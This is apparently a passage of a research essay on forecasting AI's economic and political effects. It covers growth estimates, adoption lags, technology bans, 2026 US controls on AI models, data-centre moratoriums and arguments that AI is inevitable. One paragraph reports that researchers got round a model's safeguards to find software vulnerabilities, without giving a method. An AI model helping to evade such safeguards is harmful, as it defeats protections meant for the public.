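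Binder's figures support part of this. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for producing any material, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Even a superintelligence couldn't make these metals with a tenth of the energy used now. It could use less metal, which is how Binder's solar design saves most of its energy.

People who argue that industry could grow very quickly usually point to how fast living things reproduce. Some algae and bacteria double every couple of hours, and fruit fly populations can double in days. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots run the factories, and finally nanotechnology takes over. Its estimate for the robot stage is one doubling a year with current physical technology. Its estimate for nanotechnology, a doubling every few days or weeks,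 is based on biological analogies and on how costs have fallen with experience in other industries.

Biology refutes the claim that no physical system can double in days, but it is much weaker evidence about factories. Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy. Denain and Ho also consider the fruit fly comparison weak evidence on its own, since a forecaster can easily get a different answer by choosing a different organism or industry. Nanotechnology that had to store power overnight and send it across a country would face the same costs as Binder's solar power system. If it could do everything locally, Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days.

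*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a slower forecast that relies on fewer inventions. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots replaced all workers and the economy reinvested everything it made, physical output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take nearly two years at today's costs. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive minerals would barely slow growth.

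These growth rates apply to an economy that is already automated. In Binder's model, which starts from today's economy, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again. A forecaster who applied doubling times of weeks from the day AGI arrived would predict this growth far too early.

Binder expects the biggest constraints to be "political rather than physical", but also argues that regulation probably wouldn't stop the growth, because some country would always be tempted to allow it. The production tables can't support that argument because it is about how governments behave. Someone who reposted Binder's interview in Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

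Binder also treats slow adoption as a minor matter, calling a few years' delay a "rounding error" when AGI might arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether the explosion will ever happen, but a few years could determine whether a forecast with a 2035 deadline comes true.

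## Economic evidence on the gap between capability and use

Binder treats the few years between a technology working and people using it as a "rounding error". Researchers have measured this gap for AI and for older technologies, and their estimates range from months to decades. Some of the best-known figures measure only what machines could do.

### What the 47% measured

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. The paper became one of the most cited studies of automation.

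Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They judged that it could for 37. They then trained a statistical model on these judgments, using nine ratings of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each job needs, and applied it to 702 occupations. They classed an occupation as "high risk" if its estimated probability of automation was at least 0.7.

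Frey and Osborne's scores are probabilities of technical feasibility, so the telemarketers' score of 0.99 did not mean a 99% chance that firms would replace them by some date. They suggested "perhaps a decade or two" and did not estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. They left out wages, equipment prices, regulation and public acceptance. The headline share of jobs at high risk also depends heavily on the threshold. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, calculated that 64% of jobs would be at high risk with a threshold of 0.5, and 31% with a threshold of 0.9.

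Many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. Even ITIF's *Oops* (2022), a think-tank article written to debunk the figure, describes it as the share of jobs that technology "would likely" eliminate within 20 years. Osborne and Frey objected in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that the study "wasn't even a prediction". Their objection is mostly fair, but they had invited the misreading by describing the probability scale in the 2013 paper as a rough timeline, on which high-scoring occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

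Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% between 2013 and 2018, compared with 10.9% in the others. Coelli and Borland found that the scores added nothing to an older and simpler classification of jobs by how routine they are. Employment in one high-risk occupation, personal care aides, nearly doubled. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) used its own measure of risk and found a similar pattern in 21 countries. From 2012 to 2019, employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half.

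Later data look a little worse for the high-risk group. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) followed 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024 in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. Employment in the 36 high-risk occupations fell by an average of 3%. The number of telemarketers fell by 51%, while the number of fashion models, whom Frey and Osborne had scored at 0.98, rose by 131%. The average gives every occupation equal weight, so leaving out fashion models would double the decline to about 6%.

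None of this shows how much work machines took over, because an occupation can automate many of its tasks and still grow if demand for its product rises. The job figures refute the popular reading of the 47% estimate, but they are weak evidence about the technical claim.

The technical claim also had problems. Frey and Osborne thought creative and social work would resist automation, but Broady and colleagues point out that writing, programming and customer service are now among the occupations most exposed to AI. In 2018 Osborne and Frey said that Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had proved their model right about waiters. Eatsa had shown that a restaurant could work without waiters, but this was not enough to keep the chain open, and it closed its last restaurants in 2019.

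### Which tasks are worth automating

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, added the economic analysis that the 47% estimate lacked. They identified 420 tasks that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans, and asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be. They then compared the cost of building and running such a system with the cost of the workers' time.

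Their simplest example is a bakery whose five bakers each cost $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't spoiled. A camera system that took over the checking would save:

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

Svanberg and colleagues assume that a system lasts five years and discount future money by 5% a year. They estimate that a full system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, excluding data and computing. A "bare-bones" version, with free data and computing and a small engineering team, costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. These figures give the following totals for the bakery.

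| Option | Cost over five years | Bakers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The bakers' own time | $65,000 | n/a |
| Bare-bones system | $723,000 | 55 |
| Full system, before data and computing | $2.87 million | 219 |

The bakery should keep checking by eye, even though a machine could do it. A firm that sold one shared system to 44 such bakeries could roughly break even, if selling and installing it cost nothing.

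Svanberg and colleagues found that US firms would gain by automating vision tasks that account for only 23% of the pay for all such tasks. Under the bare-bones assumptions, this share rose to 49%. Cutting engineering costs alone by 80% raised it from 23% to at most 33%. The share rises slowly because many of the tasks are small and scattered across small firms. Each further increase requires a much larger fall in cost than the last.

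Cheaper computing alone would therefore not help the bakery, since the bare-bones system already gets its computing free. The bigger change is that a bakery no longer has to build its own system. If a baker photographs ingredients 100 times a day and a general-purpose model checks each picture for one cent, the bill is $365 a year, far below the $14,400 that the checking costs now. The one-cent price is invented, but even at ten times that price the model would cost only about a quarter as much. The remaining obstacles are the model's mistakes and the baker's time, since picking up the flour and photographing it takes about as long as looking at it.

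A later estimate from the same research group is lower. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimate that individual firms would gain by automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks. The two models differ, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI became a worse investment after 2024. The earlier model included only systems that match a human worker. The new one lets a firm choose how accurate a system to buy. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so firms often do best by automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people. The share rises substantially if one system can serve every firm that does the same task.

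These results fit poorly with forecasts that "AI will do this task", because the most profitable outcome may be for AI to do 70% of the task indefinitely.

### Exposure compared with observed use

Svanberg and Li estimated what firms should do, but records of conversations with AI models give some evidence of what people actually do. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic compared the tasks that people bring to Claude at work with a 2023 rating of which tasks a language model could help people do at least twice as fast. In computer and mathematical occupations, a model could in theory speed up 94% of tasks by that much, while observed use covered 33%.

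The gap is only an indirect measure of the lag, because the two numbers measure different things. Massenkoff and McCrory gave full weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely and half weight to tasks on which Claude only assists, so an occupation that used Claude as an assistant on every task would score 50%. Their data also covered only Claude users, and most people who use AI use something else. Both choices make the gap look bigger than it is. However, the ratings date from early 2023, and a list made today would probably include more tasks, which would widen the gap.

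Some of the gap clearly comes from a lack of adoption. For example, a language model could speed up authorising drug refills, but the researchers had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Coverage also varied widely between jobs. It was 75% for computer programmers, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in jobs with no coverage.

Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations was about 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. The US government's projected job growth was slightly lower in occupations with more observed use, falling by 0.6 percentage points for every ten-point increase in use. It had no such relation to the theoretical capability rating. This is modest support for measuring use separately from capability, though it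 compares one forecast with another.

### Radiology since 2016

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

US hospitals kept training radiologists, with a record 1,208 positions offered in 2025, and radiologists' average pay had risen 48% since 2015 to $520,000, as Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine *Works in Progress*. The ten years in Hinton's forecast ended in late 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists to read scans.

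Hinton's forecast was about capability, and later evidence gives it some support. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) tested AI in a Swedish breast-screening programme with more than 80,000 women, where two radiologists normally read each scan. AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and the programme found at least as many cancers as it did with standard double reading. But whether to stop training radiologists depends on what hospitals will do, and hospitals consider much more than accuracy. Mousa notes that many systems detect only one or a few conditions and perform worse outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. Regulators and insurers are also wary of systems that work unsupervised.

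Interpreting images is also only part of a radiologist's job. In one study that Mousa cites, it took up just 36% of radiologists' time. If AI halved that time, it would free 18% of a radiologist's working day, which a 22% increase in the number of patients would fill. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that his remark had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about timing but not direction.

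### Driverless cars

Frey and Osborne expected most transport workers to be in the first wave of automation, and industry leaders were even more confident. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

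These forecasts failed in different ways. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so the technology worked in one sunny city before Zimmer's deadline. But driverless cars were still far from providing most rides. Musk's forecast also failed on the technology, since Tesla didn't begin its robotaxi service until June 2025, with an employee in each car.

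Use has since grown quickly. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had provided 15 million rides in 2025, over three times its 2024 total, and was now providing more than 400,000 a week. Its target for the end of 2026 was a million a week. Someone who had concluded in 2022 that driverless taxis were a failure would have been wrong, as Zimmer was about 2021. Fast growth can still be hard to forecast. Driverless cars had about 0.3% of US ride-hailing trips when LEAP's experts forecast 20% for 2030. That share would reach 24% if it tripled every year for four years, but only 5% if it doubled every year.

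### "AI as Normal Technology" and the electric factory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we should expect delays like these. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, getting people to adopt them, and slowly reorganising firms and industries around them. Releasing a better model every few months does little to speed up the reorganisation. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, organisations also have to test a system in real conditions before they trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

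One major precedent for the gap between capability and use is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners who bought electric motors often just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new factories and people who knew how to run them, and owners had little reason to scrap buildings that still worked.

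Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share reached about half around 1919, and the surge in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

The story explains well why a working technology can go unused, but the 40-year figure overstates the delay. Practical alternating-current motors came only in the late 1880s, and power was expensive and unavailable in many places for years. Part of the 40 years was therefore spent improving the technology and making it cheaper. Electric motors' share rose from under 5% in 1899 to about half 20 years later. Electricity also needed power stations and wires, whereas AI reaches offices through computers they already have.

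### Where use has kept up

OpenAI released ChatGPT free on the web in November 2022, and by July 2025 about 10% of the world's population had adopted it, according to research cited by Broady and colleagues. Users didn't need new equipment or a manager's permission.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this by arguing that counting users exaggerates adoption. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. This is a good answer for ChatGPT. LEAP's later starting figure of about 4% of work hours is also low for a technology with so many users.

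It works less well for programming. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This is intensive use in skilled, well-paid work, 19 months after the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic is unusual, since its engineers know the model better than anyone and it has a strong incentive to use its own product. But Broady and colleagues report that Spotify, a music streaming company, has also said that most of its developers no longer need to write code themselves.

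Programmers can adopt AI quickly because they can test code within minutes, undo mistakes easily and use the result without a licence or a new building. But engineers still direct and review the work, so even in programming, AI that writes 90% of the code does less than 90% of the job.

The programming case also shows that a forecast of use can be right in one place but wrong in general. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, without saying whose code. Anthropic's filing shows that at least one company has passed that level, but nobody has shown that programmers worldwide had done so by September 2025.

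### When a measured lag can go into a forecast

The delays in the cases above vary widely, partly because they are measured between different starting and ending events. This makes it hard for a forecaster who expects a capability in 2028 to estimate when it will be used by adding a typical delay.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electrification | First central power station, 1882 | Half of factory power, about 1919 | 37 years |
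| The same, later start | Under 5% of factory power, 1899 | Half of factory power, about 1919 | 20 years |
| Driverless taxis | Public service in Phoenix, 2020 | Has not reached 1% of US ride-hailing trips in LEAP's 2025 figures | 5 years and counting |
| ChatGPT | Launch, November 2022 | 10% of the world's population, July 2025 | 32 months |
| Code at Anthropic | Release of Claude Code, February 2025 | Over 90% of code contributions, September 2026 | 19 months |

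The choice of precedent can matter more than the forecast of capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI able to do some kind of office work has a 50% chance of arriving in 2028, a 30% chance of arriving in 2031 and a 20% chance of arriving after 2035. If adoption is slow, there is a 30% chance that most firms use it within four years and a 60% chance that they do within seven. The probability of widespread use by 2035 is then:

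0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39

If adoption instead resembles programming, with chances of 90% within four years and 96% within seven, the probability is 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.75. Ignoring the adoption lag would give 80%, which is a trivial error here but a serious one in the slow case.

An adoption lag is most likely to recur when the new technology faces the same obstacles as the old one. Radiology is a reasonable guide to other medical work in which errors can kill and a professional has to sign the result, but a poor guide to translating product descriptions. Electrification is a reasonable guide where firms have to rebuild their operations to benefit, as a warehouse might, but not where a worker can paste a question into a website. Laws can also shorten or lengthen the lag independently of these obstacles.

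Measured adoption lags are also biased, because historians mostly study technologies that people eventually adopted. The average delay therefore leaves out technologies that never spread, such as the supersonic jets and undersea colonies on Kahn and Wiener's list. A forecaster who adds 20 years to every prediction assumes that people will eventually adopt every technology.

More importantly, the adoption lag may depend on the capability itself. Hospitals have been slow to adopt systems that detect one disease, partly because someone still has to look for all the others. A system that could do a radiologist's entire job would remove that reason for waiting, but not the legal ones. Nearly all the evidence on AI adoption comes from systems that do part of a job and need people to fit them into the rest. Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise their assumptions about AGI timelines if,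 for example, AI becomes able to complete multiweek software projects on its own. That would also be a good reason to remeasure the adoption lag.

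## Political decisions that stopped, slowed or sped up feasible technologies

Laws can keep a technology out of use even when it works and would pay for itself. Past cases show how much the use of technologies that people could already build depended on governments and the public. They also show how easily people blame politics for failures that high costs or weak demand would have caused anyway.

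### Supersonic flight over land

In the mid-1960s American companies were competing to design a supersonic airliner, mostly at public expense, while Britain and France were building a rival, Concorde. Time's *Push for the SST* reported that estimates of the world market had risen from 200 planes to 400. The US Senate voted to stop funding the American plane in 1971, and two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over US land. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, mainly across the Atlantic, and stopped in 2003.

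A forecaster in 1965 had good reason to expect restrictions on supersonic flight. A plane produces a boom along its whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974) describes a Kennedy administration proposal in which planners expected "some scattered public reaction" to a boom of 1.5 pounds per square foot and "probable public reaction" at 2. Concorde's boom was close to 2. In 1964 the FAA tested about 1,250 booms over Oklahoma City. About 40% of residents believed the booms had damaged their homes, although engineers found little structural damage, according to the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions' *SST’s promise of speed and new science may be slowed by ANTI-NOISE*.

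American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane*, a critique of the supersonic plane, underestimated regulators when it asked who would enforce a rule that kept supersonic flights over water. The FAA did, and its ban on supersonic flight over land was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it.

But the ban explains only part of the failure. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, before the ban took effect, mainly because it cost more to run and carried fewer people than the new wide-body jets. They may also have seen the ban coming, since the FAA had proposed it in 1970. A forecast from about 1980 is a better test of whether other causes mattered, because it already allowed for the ban. It predicted a market for 300 to 500 supersonic airliners by 2010, flying long routes over water, but there were none that year.

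The ban also affected costs. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, stresses the learning curve, the tendency of unit costs to fall as manufacturers gain experience. A common rule of thumb for aircraft is that each doubling of total output cuts the cost of building the next plane by 20%. Manufacturers built 20 Concordes, counting prototypes. Reaching 400 would have taken 4.3 doublings, so by that rule the 400th plane would have cost about 38% (0.8^4.3) as much to build as the 20th. But a larger market would not have cut the fuel bill, which was a large part of Concorde's problem.

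### Nuclear power after the 1970s

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000. It had 104.

Slower growth in electricity demand explains a large part of the gap. US electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year. At that rate, it would have grown 6.2-fold between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. If nuclear power had still supplied the expected share of electricity, slower growth alone would have cut the 1,000 reactors to about 330. Cost and politics together account for the remaining drop from 330 to 104. This split is rough, because the planners may have assumed growth below 7%, and rising electricity prices caused some of the slowdown.

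Cost and politics are harder to separate from each other. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, high interest rates and building costs were already making reactors unattractive, and utilities had cancelled dozens of them. Stricter safety rules then lengthened construction, which added to the interest. In France, where the government backed a large building programme from 1974, nuclear power's share of electricity rose from under 10% to about three quarters by 1990. Germany is the clearest case of a political stop, because it closed its last three reactors in April 2023 while they still worked and long after the money to build them had been spent.

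### Human reproductive cloning

In January 2001 the fertility specialists Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos said they would clone a human baby within about two years. A company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but offered no evidence, and nobody has yet produced a confirmed one.

Many countries ban human cloning, including Britain since 2001. The United States has no federal law against it, although the Food and Drug Administration says anyone who tries needs its permission. The danger to the child is also a reason not to try. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 cloning attempts, and many cloned animals die young or have defects. Demand is probably small, since most infertile couples have other options.

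Human cloning may not have been technically feasible by the stated date. Scientists first reported cloning monkeys by a similar method in 2018, which suggests the two-year forecast was too optimistic. But bans and public disgust prevented the serious effort that would have tested it.

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each obstacle mattered.

| Technology | Cost or technical difficulty | Weak demand | Politics |
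|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners | Most of the failure | Some, since few passengers would pay the fares | Some, by closing overland routes |
| US nuclear power | A large part, hard to separate from politics | About half | A large part, hard to separate from cost |
| Germany's last reactors | Little | Little | Nearly all |
| Human cloning | Large, because of the danger to the child | Some | Large |

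### Technologies that people gave up

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for more cases of restraint. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated.

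| Case | Estimated value | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents served as warnings |
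| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards have more to fear from harming a volunteer than from delaying a vaccine |

The page describes eleven more cases as plausible but not investigated. Some look doubtful. Nobody knows how to build general-purpose nanotechnology, so it may not have been a temptation, and faster aeroplanes replaced airships. Even geoengineering fits awkwardly, because most of its estimated value lies decades ahead and would go to the whole world. The test for inclusion also varies. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) includes actors who merely "showed hesitation or caution", so a delay would count as well as a refusal.

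These cases show that restraint is possible, but a forecaster can't estimate from them alone how common it is. AI Impacts would also have to count the tempting technologies that people went on to develop.

### Apollo and solar power

Governments have also made unlikely things happen. When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had put one man in space, for 15 minutes. NASA's share of federal spending rose above 4% by 1966, and the landing came in July 1969. For most of the decade a majority of Americans thought the programme wasn't worth its cost, so polls would have been a poor guide to the outcome.

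Forecasters would also have been wrong to assume that political support for the space program would last. In September 1969 a group led by Vice President Agnew set out plans that could have put people on Mars in the 1980s. President Nixon did not adopt them, and NASA's budget kept falling. Rockets had not become worse, but the political reason to fund them weakened once America had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon.

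Solar subsidies had a longer effect. From 2000, German law guaranteed owners of solar panels an above-market price for their electricity for 20 years. This created a large market, and Chinese manufacturers, helped by local governments and state banks, built factories to supply it. Panels became so cheap that people bought them even in countries with little subsidy. In 2009 the International Energy Agency projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar power by 2030, but the world passed that level in 2016. The agency's main scenario assumed that governments would adopt no new policies, but they did.

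Political decisions raised the technical and economic probabilities of both Apollo and solar power, so a forecaster would have had to consider those decisions first.

### Washington's controls on AI in 2026

Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reports that President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI planned for 21 May 2026, saying he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

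The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

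On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

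Anthropic and the government disagree about what led to the export controls. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned on 1 July.

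OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. Under pressure from the administration, it first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes. The administration reportedly finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

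Some people had predicted this. On 7 May the James Madison Institute, a think tank, warned that vetting models before release could turn into licensing. When Trump signed the order, a writer at another think tank argued that it amounted to compulsory approval. On 26 June the same writer said in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the prediction had been correct.

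An article in the online law journal Just Security, published shortly before the controls, was a worse guide. It predicted that courts would block any permit system without a plausible statutory basis. This wasn't strictly wrong, because the forecast was conditional and the Commerce Department used existing export powers. But readers could easily have concluded that the government could not stop a release, and the government stopped one within days.

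None of these forecasts included a probability. Prediction markets did, but the only figures come from a weak source, Tech Jack Solutions (2026). In mid-June, the markets put the chance of Americans regaining access by 1 July at 58% to 67%. Access returned that day, which gives the markets a Brier score between 0.11 and 0.18, better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Traders were predicting how long a known restriction would last, which is easier than predicting that a government would impose one.

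The administration's stated views would also have misled a forecaster. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a White House that says AI shouldn't be regulated but intervenes case by case.

Congress could give such interventions a firmer legal basis. In early December, Transformer counted three major proposals to create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before the release of any advanced model. None had become law, and any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. A forecast that "Congress will regulate AI" therefore needs a date as well as a definition of "regulate".

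### Local opposition to data centres

US towns and counties have passed more than 300 bans or temporary halts on data centres since 2023, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). Voters favoured tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local data centre measures decided by the day after the November 2026 midterm elections (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Those 16 projects represented an estimated $64 billion of planned investment (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

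In February, the research firm Sightline predicted that new proposals for moratoriums would "meaningfully increase" the risk of delays and cancellations, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline did not quantify the increase in the quoted forecast.

Local bans on data centres seem to have had little effect on computing capacity so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports the results of a project-by-project check by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry. Areas with moratoriums had about 21 GW of planned data centres, but only 2.3 GW, or 11%, was likely to be late. That is equal to 6% of the 38 GW due to open in 2027. Many bans don't cover the site, permit or timeline of any real project. For example, Boise had no applications for "mega data centers" when it banned them.

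A forecaster who counted bans would therefore have greatly overestimated the delay. Dramatic predictions about supply problems spread in a similar way. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) trace that claim to a Bloomberg article about Chinese electrical parts, which other outlets repeated under blunter headlines.

The 2.3 GW figure may be too low, however. It leaves out a pause in Texas and can't include projects that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments restricting data centres before any developer applies, and New York has a statewide moratorium on very large new ones. Local opposition could therefore reduce capacity in 2030 by much more than it does in 2027.

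### Is AI inevitable?

Some people argue that political obstacles can only delay advanced AI. The argument usually goes like this:

1. People can build AI that is far more capable than humans.
2. Whoever builds it will gain great wealth or power.
3. If a technology is feasible and well rewarded, someone will build it, because anyone who holds back will lose to a rival.
4. Therefore, someone will build it.

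Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find an early version of the inevitability claim in a 1993 paper by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who expected people to stop at nothing to be first. They think believers in a coming transformation bear a heavy burden of proof, because believers must show that intelligence doesn't have to be biological and that we could recognise it in a machine, that long-run historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Believers can call the outcome inevitable only if they are certain of all three claims. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, given the ones before it, would be only 51% confident in all three.

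Past trends can't make a forecast certain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the history of technology, while the physicist Theodore Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will level off. Fisher and Severini criticize both. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

Some of their evidence for doubting the technology has not held up well. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's concern that AI trained on human behaviour won't outperform humans, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's part in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that MoveTheNeedle.news described. The first premise looks stronger in late 2026 than it did when they wrote, although it still isn't certain and doesn't establish any dates.

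The second premise holds only if the reward is real. In November 1962 the head of the US aviation agency warned President Kennedy that America could lose its lead in civil aviation and over 50,000 jobs to Concorde. This fear of a foreign rival helped start the American supersonic programme. The United States cancelled the programme in 1971 and lost very little, because Concorde failed commercially. AI companies already earn large revenues, so the reward is much less speculative for them. But a company or government that thinks it might lose control of a superintelligence has to weigh that risk against the profit.

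The third premise is the weakest if taken as a general rule. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, and Germany closed working nuclear reactors. Its defenders can reply that no one lost a war or a dominant industry by forgoing human cloning or closing reactors, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might.

Biological weapons are a better precedent for this reply. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, but this did not lead the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 but secretly expanded its own programme.

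Competition between states affected American policy in 2026. Trump postponed the executive order to protect the country's lead, and RANE's analysts warned that the June restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory. Competition did not stop the government from forcing the withdrawal of two of the most advanced American models for almost three weeks, though it may have shortened the restrictions.

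The competitive argument is also stronger when more rivals could build the technology. If five countries could build advanced AI and each independently had an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back is 0.8^5, or 33%. With two countries, it is 64%. A treaty that inspectors could enforce would make the countries' decisions depend on one another and could raise both figures, while mutual suspicion could lower them.

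Believing that a technology is inevitable may weaken efforts to restrain it. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, goes further and calls forecasts of inevitability "politics masked as predictions", since the people who make the loudest ones are often building the technology. Their stake in the technology is a good reason to check the forecasts, but it doesn't make them false.

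Even if the argument succeeds and superintelligence is inevitable, it need not arrive by any particular date. Suppose the chance that someone builds it is 5% in each year that nobody has yet done so. The chance that it is built within 100 years is then 99.4%, but the chance for the nine years from 2027 to 2035 is only 37%. If governments halved the annual chance to 2.5%, the 100-year figure would fall only to 92%, while the figure for 2035 would fall to 20%.

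## Tests of splitting a forecast into stages

No published study appears to have compared the scores of forecasters told to use a layered framework with those of forecasters who answered the same questions without one. Costs, customers and governments often determine whether people use a technology, but estimating these conditions separately may not improve forecasts. The closest evidence comes from experiments on breaking up other kinds of estimates and from a few AI forecasts built from separate steps.

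### Splitting a quantity into parts

Breaking a hard question into components is standard advice. Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* recommends it but does not present it as the result of a test.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested splitting an estimate into parts with 280 people who answered advertisements in a University of Oregon newspaper. Some participants estimated a quantity directly. Others estimated several parts, chosen by the researchers, that multiply to give the same quantity. The table shows the typical error as a ratio, so 2 means an answer twice or half the true value.

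| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
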